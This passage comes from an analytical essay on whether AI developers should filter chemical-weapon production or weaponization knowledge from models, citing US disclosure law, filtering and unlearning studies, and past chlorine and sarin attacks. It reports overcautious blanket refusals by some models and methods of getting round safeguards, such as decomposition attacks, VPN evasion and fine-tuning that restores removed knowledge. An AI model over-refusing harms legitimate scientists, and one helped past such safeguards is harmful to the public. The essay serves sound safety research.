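Another area of US law is closer to the developer's problem, because it covers industrial chemicals and information that can help both planners and attackers. Under the Clean Air Act, a plant that holds more than a threshold quantity of certain dangerous substances, including all three of the chemicals here, must file a risk management plan with EPA. Each plan includes an off-site consequence analysis, which describes a worst-case release and some more likely ones, and estimates how far the danger would extend and how many people live within that distance. The analysis therefore combines information on dispersion and dose with much of what an attacker would want to know about targeting.

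EPA's original 1996 rules required the plans to be public, and by the late 1990s this meant they might be collected in a searchable national database on the Internet. According to EHS Today's *RMP Law Reduces Most Propane Rules*, a trade-press report of the time, fear that terrorists would misuse worst-case scenarios posted online led Congress to pass the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* in August 1999.

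Congress restricted the parts of a plan that evaluate release scenarios, and any electronic database that EPA made from them, but not the plan's executive summary. Officials could disclose the restricted material to the public only as the act and its regulations allowed, and could not release state or national rankings that identified plants based on it. The restriction also bound government contractors, members of local emergency planning bodies and approved researchers. The act exempted the material from freedom of information requests, at first for a year and then for as long as regulations were in place. Anyone who wilfully broke the rules could be fined for each plant whose analysis they disclosed, up to a million dollars in a year, but not imprisoned.

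In the act, Congress restricted information about the consequences of a chemical release, but not about how plants make, store or use their chemicals. A reader could still find the chemistry of phosgene in any technical library.

Congress also left large gaps, apparently on purpose. The act applies only to the people it names, so a journalist who obtained an analysis elsewhere could print it. A plant's owner can release its own analysis to everyone, and a state can publish data it collects under its own laws. Even the officials bound by the act may pass on the same facts if they don't use the format of the plan or EPA's database. Most plants had to hold a public meeting within 180 days to discuss their plans, including a summary of the consequence analysis. Congress seems to have worried much more about a national collection that anyone could search and copy from a distance than about neighbours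 learning what might happen to them.

The act gave the President a year to assess both the added risk of crime from Internet posting and the safety benefits of disclosure, and then to issue regulations. In a fact sheet on the resulting rule, EPA and the Department of Justice (2000) reported that public access would give firms an incentive to reduce the risk of accidents, while an online database would increase the risk of deliberate releases. The rule tried to keep the benefit and avoid the risk by giving different readers different access:

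| Reader | Access under the act and the 2000 rule |
|---|---|
| State and local officials | Analyses for plants in their own state, for official use, and others on request |
| Approved researchers | Analyses with the plants identified, but no right to pass them on |
| Any member of the public | Paper copies for up to ten plants a month, in federal reading rooms |
| Local residents and workers | Also the analyses of plants that could affect their area |
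| Internet users | The rest of each plan, and the less sensitive parts of the analysis |

Visitors to a reading room must show photo identification and may take handwritten notes, but they may not copy or remove the documents. The rule also created an indicator system that people can use to check whether an address might be within reach of a release. The system doesn't include the underlying analysis, but it does include instructions for finding out which plants are involved. EPA and the Department of Justice justified the system with the finding that people respond more to information already interpreted for them. A language model could similarly help a resident understand a local hazard without ranking the country's plants by how many people they could kill.

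Right-to-know groups objected to the restrictions, arguing that secrecy leaves the dangerous stocks in place and removes the public pressure that might persuade a firm to reduce them or switch to a safer process. The government's assessment supported part of this argument, finding that disclosure encourages prevention. The dispute has continued. Earthjustice, an environmental law organisation, counts better public access to hazard information among the benefits of a stricter 2024 EPA rule, and argues that the rule as a whole would save lives.

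### Where the rules stand in 2026

The basic arrangement of 1999 and 2000 is still in place. EPA's website listed the federal reading rooms and the address indicator in May 2026. PolicyRisk's *EPA Seeks to Renew Chemical Accident Data Reporting Rules*, a summary of a notice from late 2025, gives the number of reading rooms as 55, with the same limit of ten plants a month.

The current argument is about public access to the less sensitive information outside the consequence analyses. EPA expanded this access in 2017, repealed much of the expansion in 2019, and restored and extended it in 2024. Under the 2024 rule, plants must give members of the public chemical hazard information on request. They have until 10 May 2027 to comply, according to the March 2026 edition of Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*.

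In February 2026 EPA proposed to reverse course again in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). The proposal would end the duty to answer requests and fix a list of what EPA shares through its own online tool. EPA would also remove the tool's map and let people search only by county or plant name, according to National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026). The consequence analyses would stay out of the tool. Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements* reports that EPA cites security concerns for narrowing access. EPA took comments until 10 April 2026. In January, the earlier edition of Mondaq's alert reported that EPA expected to issue a final rule late in the year.

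The map that the proposal would drop contains no secrets, but it makes public information easier to use, for both residents and attackers. A language model does the same for nearly everything it has learned, so a developer might have reason to worry about material that a government is willing to leave in a reading room.

The 1999 act is probably the best legal precedent for removing weaponization knowledge. Congress left information about industrial chemistry alone and restricted the information that could most help an attacker choose a target. But it restricted only the results of analyses for identified plants, not the methods, and EPA still publishes guidance on the analysis because plants have to do it. The act therefore supports a narrower rule than proponents might like, since it is a precedent for removing compiled lists of vulnerable sites but a poor one for removing a model's knowledge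 of dispersion or dose.

It is also a precedent for restricting access, which is different from removal. Emergency planners and approved researchers kept access to the full analyses. If a developer removes the same knowledge from a model, no user can regain access to it through that model by proving who they are.

### The emergency planner's objection

Critics of the second position can point out that emergency planners need nearly everything a broad version would remove. A local planning committee near a chlorine plant must know how far a cloud could travel, what concentration endangers the residents of a nursing home, and whether people should leave or stay indoors. Fire crews must answer the same questions in much less time. A model without knowledge of dose and dispersion could not explain an exposure guideline or help a planner check ALOHA's output. It might also give a confident wrong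 answer, which could be worse than none if someone relied on it during a leak.

This harm would fall on people who work to reduce casualties from these same chemicals. Accidental leaks from plants and transport happen every year. EPA and the Department of Justice acknowledged their significant toll in the fact sheet, but added that one successful attack on a plant could do more damage than many accidents. A developer who makes responders less capable to hinder attackers could easily increase deaths, and the responders would also be less capable after an attack.

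Proponents have a good reply, which is to narrow their proposal. They can remove only munitions knowledge and attack planning, and leave toxicology, exposure guidelines and dispersion modelling in the model. Attack planning here means text about using dose, dispersion or targeting to hurt people. This version would keep explanations of guideline levels and instructions for using ALOHA to plan an evacuation, but remove a document about maximizing deaths even if it contained much of the same science. Emergency planners would lose very little, and the Convention's separate treatment of munitions gives this version some legal support.

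The narrow version sacrifices little, but it may also achieve less. Munitions are the easiest part to remove because they belong to military programmes, but a person who has bought or stolen an industrial gas may have no use for them. Knowledge closer to dose and dispersion would be more useful to that person, and the narrow version leaves it in place. Removing attack planning has a related weakness. An evacuation plan identifies the people in greatest danger so that responders can move them first, and a capable model that understands such plans might be able to reason backwards from them without having read any texts about attacks.

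Of the four parts, those that a developer can remove most easily may matter least for these three chemicals. Proponents can still say that a developer should take an easy precaution even if it stops few attackers, and that a model doesn't need munitions manuals anyway. These points seem right and are good reasons to remove munitions knowledge and explicit attack plans, but they give little reason to expect that removal would do much to stop someone who already has a cylinder of chlorine.

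## The case for controlling use and leaving the knowledge in place

The third position is to remove neither kind of knowledge, because removing either may stop few attackers and hurt honest users. Its supporters would leave the chemistry, toxicology and history of gas warfare in the model and control who can get answers about them.

Their main argument resembles the general purpose criterion, under which chlorine becomes a weapon because of what its holder intends. An answer about chlorine likewise becomes dangerous because of what the user intends, and a developer can learn something about that intent only when somebody asks. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) uses the term "grey-zone requests" for those whose harmfulness depends on who makes them and why. For example, a fire officer and an attacker could ask in the same words how far gas from a leaking tank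 could travel. Without controls on use, the developer must either withhold the answer from both or give it to both.

### Why Anthropic decided against filtering

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, made the practical case in a post on X. He granted that filtering is very attractive in one respect, because nobody would need to worry about jailbreaks or stolen weights if a model knew little about a dangerous topic. But Anthropic had looked into filtering for chemical and biological weapons production and decided it was not the right fit. Removing only very specific material, such as text directly about these weapons, had fairly small effects on the models' abilities in these fields. Broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved it, but probably only by removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less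 useful to scientists. He was not sure the reduction in risk would justify that.

Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models use tools to do their own research and rely less on what they learned in training. Anthropic tried to filter this kind of data too, but Wei said "it wasn't enough assurance against misuse". He preferred Constitutional Classifiers, the separate checking models that Sharma and colleagues described, because engineers can update them as new threats and jailbreaks appear. He did not rule out filtering for other subjects, especially ones with few legitimate uses.

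Wei's finding about specific text weakens the case for the narrow versions of both removal positions, which depend on a small body of text that few honest users need. If a model does almost as well without that text, it presumably works out much of the content from ordinary science. But Wei gave no figures, and an earlier Anthropic experiment looked more encouraging for removal. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reported a 33% relative reduction in accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities, measured against random guessing, while preserving useful abilities. The two results may be compatible, since a model could do noticeably worse on a test and still give an attacker nearly as much help.

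Suppose a filter worked perfectly, so that the model knew nothing hazardous, lost nothing else, and could not relearn the material. With web search, it could still find a hazardous document and explain it to the user. To stop this, the developer would have to train the model not to do so or monitor what it does, and controls good enough to prevent it would seem to make the filter unnecessary. This argument is strong for models that run on the developer's own servers, provided the controls are very reliable. If they sometimes fail, a filter still limits what an attacker can get from the model alone.

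### Harmless pieces that combine into a harmful whole

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, suggest why narrow removal might disappoint. They distinguish knowledge, such as a particular fact, from a capability, which arises when a model combines many pieces of knowledge, perhaps from different fields. A developer can find and remove the texts that contain a fact, but a capability may not correspond to any particular set of texts. They warn that a model that has unlearned a specific chemical synthesis might reconstruct it from the harmless knowledge it kept, or find a different, harder-to-detect route to a harmful substance.

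They give the chemical case as a possibility and report no experiment on it. It seems plausible for the three industrial chemicals, whose production is textbook chemistry. The same reasoning applies to weaponization knowledge, since a casualty estimate combines dispersion, toxicology and population data.

People can also get around use controls by combining harmless pieces of information. Wybitul describes decomposition attacks, in which someone splits a request that any system would refuse into a series of mundane questions. Each question looks harmless to a classifier that checks it on its own. A provider that monitors whole accounts is more likely to notice the pattern, but an attacker can spread the questions over several accounts or several companies' models. The possibility of combining information therefore counts against narrow removal, but it doesn't show that classifiers do better.

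Barez and colleagues also worry that removing a model's detailed understanding of a danger may keep it from recognizing that danger in a new setting. With toxic gases, the model might not notice that a user is planning an attack, or might not warn a user who is about to cause an accident.

### The censorship worry

Some opponents of removal object to the tools themselves. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers who learn to keep dangerous information out of models unintentionally help governments and companies that want to suppress other information. They cite reports that Chinese AI companies use keyword lists to filter political material out of training data. China's internet regulator reportedly requires each developer to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that its model must refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

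This supports the third position less than it might seem to, because Ball and Hackemann also warn about runtime controls. They rate these controls as the most superficial, but also say they are the easiest to change and take the fewest resources to misuse. Filtering requires access to the whole training process and a great deal of computing power, but its effect is fundamental, since a model cannot produce information it never saw unless someone supplies it later. Filtering may also be harder to notice, because users may just think the model is ignorant, whereas a refusal shows them that the provider is withholding something.

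The worry is more serious for some parts of weaponization knowledge, such as how chemical leaks spread, than for others. A government that wanted to spare chemical plants from public pressure could ask developers to remove information about leaks and call it a security measure, but it would have little political reason to remove information about gas munitions.

### Three ways to control use

Classifiers like those Sharma and colleagues trained are the most established of the three. A developer would have to write new categories for the industrial chemicals, since the example constitution covers mainly Schedule 1 agents. Those who favor controlling use therefore still have to decide which chemistry is sensitive. Their advantage is that they can correct a bad rule by updating the classifier, without retraining the main model.

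The second method is to verify users. In Wybitul's proposal, the provider works with experts to sort sensitive topics into categories by risk, and decides what a user must prove to access each one. The system checks every answer as the model produces it. If the user lacks the required clearance, the system can refuse and explain which check to complete. In a doubtful case, it can answer and keep a more detailed log. Wybitul suggests an identity check for moderate risks, at a one-time cost of under two dollars per user, and existing professional certificates for high risks.

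Identity verification would let people whom current systems refuse by mistake prove who they are and get an answer. It would also inconvenience some people who now get answers without it. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, and puts the share that Constitutional Classifiers wrongly refuse at around 0.5%.

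Nobody seems to have published a similar estimate for industrial chemistry. Wybitul cites the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules as evidence that experts can break a chemical hazard into parts, because the schedules list precursors as well as agents. But the schedules classify substances rather than kinds of knowledge, and they omit chlorine. A provider could probably do better by giving everyone safe-handling advice, asking for a professional affiliation before giving detailed help with phosgene production, and refusing to help anyone plan an attack. The affiliation check would still be hard to apply to chlorine, because many people who handle it, including pool owners, have no professional credentials.

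Verification also has drawbacks that a filter avoids. It links people's names to their questions, which creates a risk of surveillance and leaks, and it may exclude legitimate researchers in countries where the required certificates don't exist. Wybitul acknowledges both problems and suggests privacy-preserving logs and manual approval as partial remedies.

The remaining method works inside the model. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, call it token inoculation. They tested it mainly on biology, in three steps:

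1. A program scores each sentence in a collection of hazardous texts by how closely its wording resembles certain keywords, and puts a special token in front of the sentences that score above a threshold. The model then trains on the marked text. In the main experiment this marked 40.5% of the sentences.
2. The model trains on 2,000 hazardous questions with the answers, always with the token just before the answer. It also trains on 500 of the same questions without the token, where the correct response is a refusal.
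3. When the model is in service, the provider leaves the token out, and the model refuses.

The provider's software inserts the token at a point in the conversation that users cannot write to, so a user who discovers the token and types it gains nothing. In one test, typing it into the question raised the refusal rate on hazardous questions from 86.3% to 88.8%.

The table gives the scores for a model with 14 billion parameters. The hazardous questions come from WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the WMDP benchmark, and the harmless score is an average across biology, virology and subjects outside science.

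| Method | Hazardous biology, % correct | Harmless subjects, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2 | 79.7 |
| Token inoculation | 17.9 | 74.2 |
| Refusal training alone | 1.9 | 47.9 |
| RMU unlearning | 22.9 | 72.7 |

Guessing would give a score of 25% on the hazardous questions, but refusals count as wrong answers, so a low score does not mean that the model lacks the knowledge. When Lee and colleagues removed the answer options and let the models write freely, the model with token inoculation refused 87.9% of the hazardous questions. It also refused 30.1% of ordinary virology questions, which is less than the 48.2% for refusal training alone but would still frustrate a virologist.

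Lee and colleagues also tested whether hazardous knowledge helps a model refuse well. They varied the share of correct answers in the hazardous training questions from 30% to 100%. Models that kept more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing hazardous questions while still answering neighbouring ones, with a rank correlation of 0.54 over 24 runs. The correlation is only moderate, but it gives experimental support to the worry about blind spots.

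The method is designed to make refusals more precise, but a provider could also use the token as a switch, inserting it only for users who have passed a check. One model could then serve both the public and a vetted laboratory. Anthropic's post *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" and describes another way to do this, with removable modules. Lee and colleagues tried their method on biology and cybersecurity but not chemistry, and they assume that the provider keeps the weights secret.

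### How the controls have worked so far

Controls on use give no protection while they are off. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that, according to Anthropic's Risk Report, the company's bioweapon classifiers were off for 11 months of exchanges with contractors. Contractors are a smaller group than the public and better known to the company, so the danger may have been modest. But this kind of lapse could not have exposed knowledge that the model had never learned.

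A separate Anthropic report from September 2026 raises doubts about whether a provider can learn a user's purpose at all. *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* (The Indian Express) reports that the company blocked several scientists whose work could have helped develop biological weapons, although it could not always tell whether they were working on weapons or medicine. Anthropic said the scientists had hidden the purpose of their research, and it chose not to wait for certainty before blocking them. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) adds that one user responded to a refusal by using VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to reach less restricted models. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence said that people rarely ask for a bioweapon outright and that the threat comes from incremental,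 specialized help.

The controls did catch these people, which supports controlling use. But the third position relies on judging purpose at the moment of use, and a company with access to the conversations and accounts still found that hard in this case. It would probably be harder with industrial chemicals, because a question about phosgene from a business account is usually legitimate.

The third position is also meant to preserve useful science, but it now looks less certain to do so. Leong reports that Anthropic's latest models, such as Claude Fable 5, reject dual-use biology queries entirely. For an honest biologist without special access, such a model may be little different from a filtered one. The provider can at least reverse the policy, or exempt verified users, without training a new model.

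### Deep Ignorance and open-weight models

A developer cannot enforce any of these controls after releasing a model's weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model privately, without classifiers, identity checks or logs, and can fine-tune it to undo its refusal training. This is the strongest objection to the third position, and at least one large developer seems to accept it in part. According to OpenAI's documentation for an open-weight model, quoted in Fortune (2025), the company filtered harmful content out of the training data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by reusing filters from GPT-4o.

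O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well filtering works for such models in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. The last 50 billion tokens formed a final phase with more instructional and specialized material.

The filter has two stages. First, a language model extracted key terms from the 24,453 documents in the WMDP biology forget set, and these terms became a blocklist. Any training document with at least two of the terms went to the second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents to tell hazardous biology from ordinary text. The classifier decided whether to keep the document. More than 90% of documents passed the blocklist and needed no further review, so the whole process used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

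O'Brien and colleagues compared two filters. The strong filter used only the blocklist and removed every document it flagged, or 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final phase. The weak filter did the same in the main phase but added the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96%. To keep the amount of science similar, they replaced the removed documents with others that the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had approved.

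O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, but found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so they made two stricter versions. One kept the multiple-choice format but dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868. The other had 1,076 questions and scored each possible answer separately, so that the model could not compare them. The unfiltered model scored about 50% on the standard test. On the version with separate scoring, filtering reduced performance to the level of guessing. On the stricter multiple-choice version, the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered one but retained more hazardous knowledge than models treated with circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's activations on hazardous text. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities from filtering.

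Filtering did best when researchers tried to put the knowledge back. They fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology for up to 10,000 steps, or rounds of weight adjustment. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected by earlier methods applied after training. Even fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text quickly wore off circuit breaking, but it had no effect on the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

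O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Their attack took about 17 hours on two specialized chips, and anyone able to do that could probably run it longer. They think good training text might be the real obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. This is plausible for pandemic biology and perhaps for gas munitions, but not for chlorine production, where an attacker could start with textbooks.

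The filter failed when O'Brien and colleagues put the missing text in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. Both the filtered and unfiltered models did well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. The researchers point out that a person who can search for a document can also read it without the model's help. This argument is good when one page contains everything, but weaker when the reader needs help to understand the page or put it into practice. They also suggest that a provider could make use of this weakness by filtering its model and then giving trusted users access to a database of the missing material.

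The experiment is the best public evidence for filtering, but it is about biology, and the models were small, had no chat training and only answered short test questions. O'Brien and colleagues took WMDP-Bio as their target and explicitly did not address where to draw the boundary. Their paper also conflicts less with the earlier paper by Barez and colleagues than it might seem. Stephen Casper, Robert Kirk and Yarin Gal worked on both, and the earlier paper is mainly about unlearning from finished models.

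### O'Brien's questions for Anthropic

Kyle O'Brien replied to Wei in 2026, speaking for himself. He was glad that Wei had shared Anthropic's experience but thought that researchers needed more evidence before changing their minds about filtering. He asked:

- how far dangerous abilities fell, compared with the loss of neighbouring harmless knowledge;
- whether the filter was a simple blocklist or had several stages;
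- whether Anthropic tried to repair any damage with additional safe data, or replaced the removed documents with harmless ones from the same field;
- whether it used textbook questions or tests in which models carry out tasks;
- whether it ran the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

O'Brien said that replacing the flagged documents with general biology had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge in his own project. If Anthropic did not do this, its broad filters may have damaged more scientific knowledge than necessary. The kind of test matters too, because if Anthropic used realistic tasks with tools, its small effects and O'Brien's large ones could both be correct. Anthropic's result would then be more relevant to a real attacker.

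*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports that filtering individual tokens becomes more effective as models grow. This is some evidence against the idea that larger models simply infer what was filtered out, but it doesn't settle what a model can work out when it has time to reason and access to the web.

O'Brien proposed a compromise for companies that keep their weights private. They could train one model on filtered data and release it to most users, then continue training a copy on the removed material and offer that copy only to registered specialists. This would be cheaper than training two models from scratch. It would suit subjects with few specialists, so it could work for munitions and perhaps for phosgene production, but too many people work with chlorine for registration to be practical.

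### What search and inference can restore

A model can recover removed knowledge by finding a text that contains it or by working it out from what remains. The ratings below for the three industrial chemicals are rough judgments, since nobody appears to have measured such recovery for them.

| Knowledge | Recovery by search | Recovery by inference |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | Very easy | Fairly easy with general chemistry |
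| Evasion of purchase controls | Harder | Hard, because it depends on facts about sellers |
| Dispersion and dose | Easy for the science | Fairly easy from physics and toxicology |
| Munitions | Harder | Hard in detail |
| Attack planning | Harder | Possible in part from emergency plans |

A model is more likely to recover removed production knowledge through search and removed weaponization knowledge through inference. Every technical library covers industrial production, often in a single well-edited chapter, and *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a filtered model can make good use of such a text once it has it. For weaponization, any sensible rule leaves the model with the physics of how gases spread and the toxicology of what they do to people, and it can combine them without searching for anything suspicious. A provider can log and block searches, but has to rely on classifiers to catch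 an inference.

Search probably reduces the benefit of removing knowledge more than inference does, because non-experts usually can't check scientific claims, as Sharma and colleagues noted in another context. A published account of an industrial process is likely to be right, whereas a model's inferred casualty estimate may be badly wrong, and an untrained attacker would have no easy way to tell. Production chemistry is also easier to restore by fine-tuning, because the texts are so plentiful. On present evidence, a developer who removes production knowledge of these three chemicals should expect to lose more of the benefit than one who removes weaponization knowledge. The difference may shrink as better reasoning makes models' inferences more reliable, since the textbooks on chlorine are already about as good as an attacker could need.

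## What an attacker lacks

Removing knowledge from a model matters only if an attacker needs that knowledge and has no easy substitute. The choice between removing production knowledge and removing weaponization knowledge therefore depends on whether making the chemical or using it is the harder step. Past attacks suggest that the harder step differs from one chemical to another.

### How past attackers got their chemicals

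The chlorine attacks in Syria's civil war are the best documented. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission establishes whether anyone used a chemical as a weapon, and its Investigation and Identification Team then works out who did it. OPCW (2022) announced the mission's conclusion that an attack in October 2016 involved an industrial chlorine cylinder. OPCW (2021) released the identification team's second report, on an attack in February 2018. In its third report, the team found reasonable grounds to hold the Syrian government responsible for an attack in April 2018 that killed 43 civilians, according to UN News' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack*.

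In the 2016 case, at least, the attacker did not need to make chlorine, because industry had already produced and bottled it. Delivery seems to have been more demanding. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Says Chlorine Used in Syria Attack* reports that independent analysts argued that details at the scene of the April 2018 attack fitted a means of delivery that the government had and no non-state group in Syria did. But this advantage came from military equipment, which a language model can't provide or keep from anyone.

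Insurgents in Iraq also attacked with chlorine in 2006 and 2007, after diverting it from industrial supplies. Most accounts attribute few of the deaths to the gas itself, which again suggests that getting the chemical was easier than using it effectively. The evidence is thinner than for Syria, where international inspectors investigated.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, made its own sarin and used it in two attacks, in 1994 and 1995, that killed 20 people and made thousands ill. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) drew on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult. According to *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report on the website of CNAS, the think tank that published the study, it concluded that the cult could make sarin partly because the equipment and materials were on the open market. Richard Danzig, who led the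 project, said that someone with appropriate training can make a chemical agent by following a recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes a practical feel for the work.

Aum repeatedly failed at dissemination, but the failures that CNAS describes involved its biological agents, so they are little evidence that dissemination is the hard stage for sarin. The case as a whole is open to different readings. According to *CBRN Annotated Bib*, a survey of writing on terrorism with unconventional weapons, people often regard Aum as the only terrorist group to have used chemical weapons with even some success, but writers who discount the threat also cite the group because of the difficulties it had.

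Making a nerve agent is probably harder now than it was for Aum, which acquired its materials before the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force. In *The Sarin shortcut*, Jogalekar (2025) argues that synthesis has traditionally been the hard part because governments police the precursors. He says that more than two decades have passed without a publicly documented amateur attempt to make one, and he attributes this to scarce materials rather than a "lack of chemistry know-how". This explanation weakens the case for the production boundary. If production is the limiting stage because materials are scarce, controls on those materials provide most of the protection, and removing the knowledge from a model adds less.

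Pearson's prediction that terrorists would turn to ordinary industrial chemicals has some support from the American record. According to the National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024), domestic terrorists who used chemicals have typically chosen toxic industrial chemicals over traditional warfare agents such as sarin. That category includes more than phosgene, hydrogen cyanide and chlorine, and the pattern doesn't show that such chemicals are easy to make. Attackers may choose them because they can't make anything else. Either way, attackers mostly used chemicals that industry had already made. A Georgia Tech summary of the study lists the wide availability of industrial chemicals and poor visibility of insider threats among the factors that increase the danger.

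### A chain calculation with invented numbers

A small calculation shows how much an attacker's chances depend on whether the chemical is for sale. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

Let *make* be the chance that an attacker succeeds in making the chemical. Let *buy* be the chance of getting it in any other way, including theft and access through a job. Let *use* be the chance that an attacker who has the chemical causes the intended harm with it. Then:

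obtain = 1 − (1 − make)(1 − buy)

success = obtain × use

The product in the first line is the chance that both ways of getting the chemical fail, so subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one works.

For a chemical on open sale, suppose an attacker has a 0.2 chance of being able to make it, a 0.9 chance of being able to buy it, and a 0.3 chance of being able to use it once obtained. The chance of obtaining it is 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.92, and the chance of success is 0.92 × 0.3 = 0.276. If a developer could reduce the chance of making it to zero, the chance of success would fall only to 0.27, because nearly everyone who would have made the chemical can buy it. Halving the chance of using it would reduce the chance of success to 0.138.

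For an agent that is not for sale, the chance of buying it is zero, so the chance of success starts at 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Cutting the chance of making it from 0.2 to 0.05 reduces the chance of success to 0.015. The table also includes a chemical that, roughly like phosgene, is hard but not impossible to buy.

| Chemical | Success at the start | Make cut to 0.05 | Make cut to 0 | Use halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
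| On open sale (buy = 0.9) | 0.276 | 0.272 | 0.270 | 0.138 |
| Hard to buy (buy = 0.3) | 0.132 | 0.101 | 0.090 | 0.066 |
| Not for sale (buy = 0) | 0.060 | 0.015 | 0 | 0.030 |

With make at 0.2, preventing all production does more good than halving use only when buy is below about 0.17. So the right boundary depends on the chemical, particularly on how easily an attacker can get it ready-made. A developer could reasonably remove production knowledge for nerve agents but leave it in for chlorine.

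Halving use is a generous assumption, since narrow removal of weaponization knowledge would leave the model with dispersion and toxicology. But the result for chlorine doesn't depend on it. Cutting use by about 2%, from 0.3 to 0.293, would match the benefit of preventing production altogether. The production boundary achieves so little here that matching it is not a strong reason to remove anything.

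For agents that are not for sale, the production boundary does better in the table only because the example cuts make to a quarter and use to a half. When buy is zero, the chance of success is make times use, so halving either one halves it. To defend the production boundary for nerve agents, a proponent has to show that removal would reduce an attacker's ability to make the agent by a larger proportion than it would reduce the ability to use it. The calculation doesn't establish this, but it seems plausible because synthesis involves more steps at which a non-expert needs help.

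The narrow version of the production position would remove advice on evading purchase controls. For the chemical that is hard to buy, halving the chance of buying it from 0.3 to 0.15 reduces the chance of success from 0.132 to 0.096, nearly as much as preventing production completely would.

### What the calculation leaves out

A person can know how to do something and still be unable to do it. Danzig makes this point when he contrasts recipes with a feel for the work, citing Aum's chief biologist, who was trained on viruses and had little skill with bacteria. If an attacker has a 0.2 chance of making an agent, part of the 0.8 chance of failure comes from clumsiness, poor equipment or fear, which changing a model's knowledge doesn't directly affect. The same applies to using the agent. Hands-on skill probably matters more for making a nerve agent than for obtaining chlorine, so a developer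 shouldn't assume that the model's knowledge decides the outcome.

The calculation also treats the stages as independent, which they almost certainly are not. Someone who can make a nerve agent is likely to be better than average at using it. Suppose half of all attackers are competent, with a 0.4 chance of making the agent and a 0.6 chance of using it successfully, and the other half can do neither. The averages are still 0.2 and 0.3, but for an agent that is not for sale, average success is now half of 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.12, which is twice the earlier figure. For a chemical on open sale, average success rises only from 0.276 to 0.282 if everyone has the same 0.9 chance of buying it. Ignoring dependence therefore understates the danger mainly when attackers must make the agent themselves. It also hides the fact that the successful attackers in this example are all competent people, who may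 need a model's help least.

The calculation also omits what attackers can learn from other sources. Removing knowledge from a model lowers the chance of successful use only to what the attacker could manage with libraries, websites and other models. If that chance is 0.27, overall success with chlorine falls from 0.276 to 0.248, not to 0.138. Other sources also limit the benefit of removing knowledge about making chemicals. The National Academies report that widely available starting materials and instructional materials have lowered the barriers to using chemicals as weapons. Their point about starting materials fits poorly with Jogalekar's view, although they are describing chemical threats in general and he is describing nerve agents. For the three industrial chemicals, other sources probably reduce the benefit of removal more for making than for use, since far more has been published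 about making them.

Finally, the calculation treats all successful attacks as equally harmful and assumes that the attacker has already chosen a chemical. A successful nerve agent attack could well be worse than a successful chlorine attack, so a developer might care more about reducing the probability of a nerve agent attack, even though that probability is smaller. Attackers can also switch chemicals. If removing production knowledge makes nerve agents harder to obtain, some of the people it stops may turn to chlorine, and the removal does almost nothing to prevent chlorine attacks.

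### What developers report about chemical weapons

Measured estimates of how much a model helps at each stage would be far more useful than invented ones. System cards, the reports that developers publish when they release a model, are the natural place to look for real estimates. Anthropic's are the most relevant because one of its capability thresholds, CB-1, covers known chemical weapons. A model meets CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds "create/obtain and deploy" chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It meets the higher threshold, CB-2, if it could replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons.

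In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It took the same position three weeks earlier in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which gives the reasoning in more detail. There Anthropic writes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes the CB-1 threshold, and that it has "conservatively" treated earlier models as having passed. The classification is a decision to apply strong safeguards despite doubt, and does not demonstrate that a novice with the model could carry out a chemical attack.

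The CB-1 threshold covers making, obtaining and deploying weapons, but Anthropic's summaries of it mention only synthesis. The Opus 5.5 summary describes CB-1 as relating to "the synthesis of non-novel weapons", and the Mythos 5.1 summary is similar. This may be just shorthand, but it leaves out the routes that matter most for chlorine. A reader who saw only the summaries might conclude that Anthropic had found production to be the dangerous stage, but Anthropic has not published a result that shows this.

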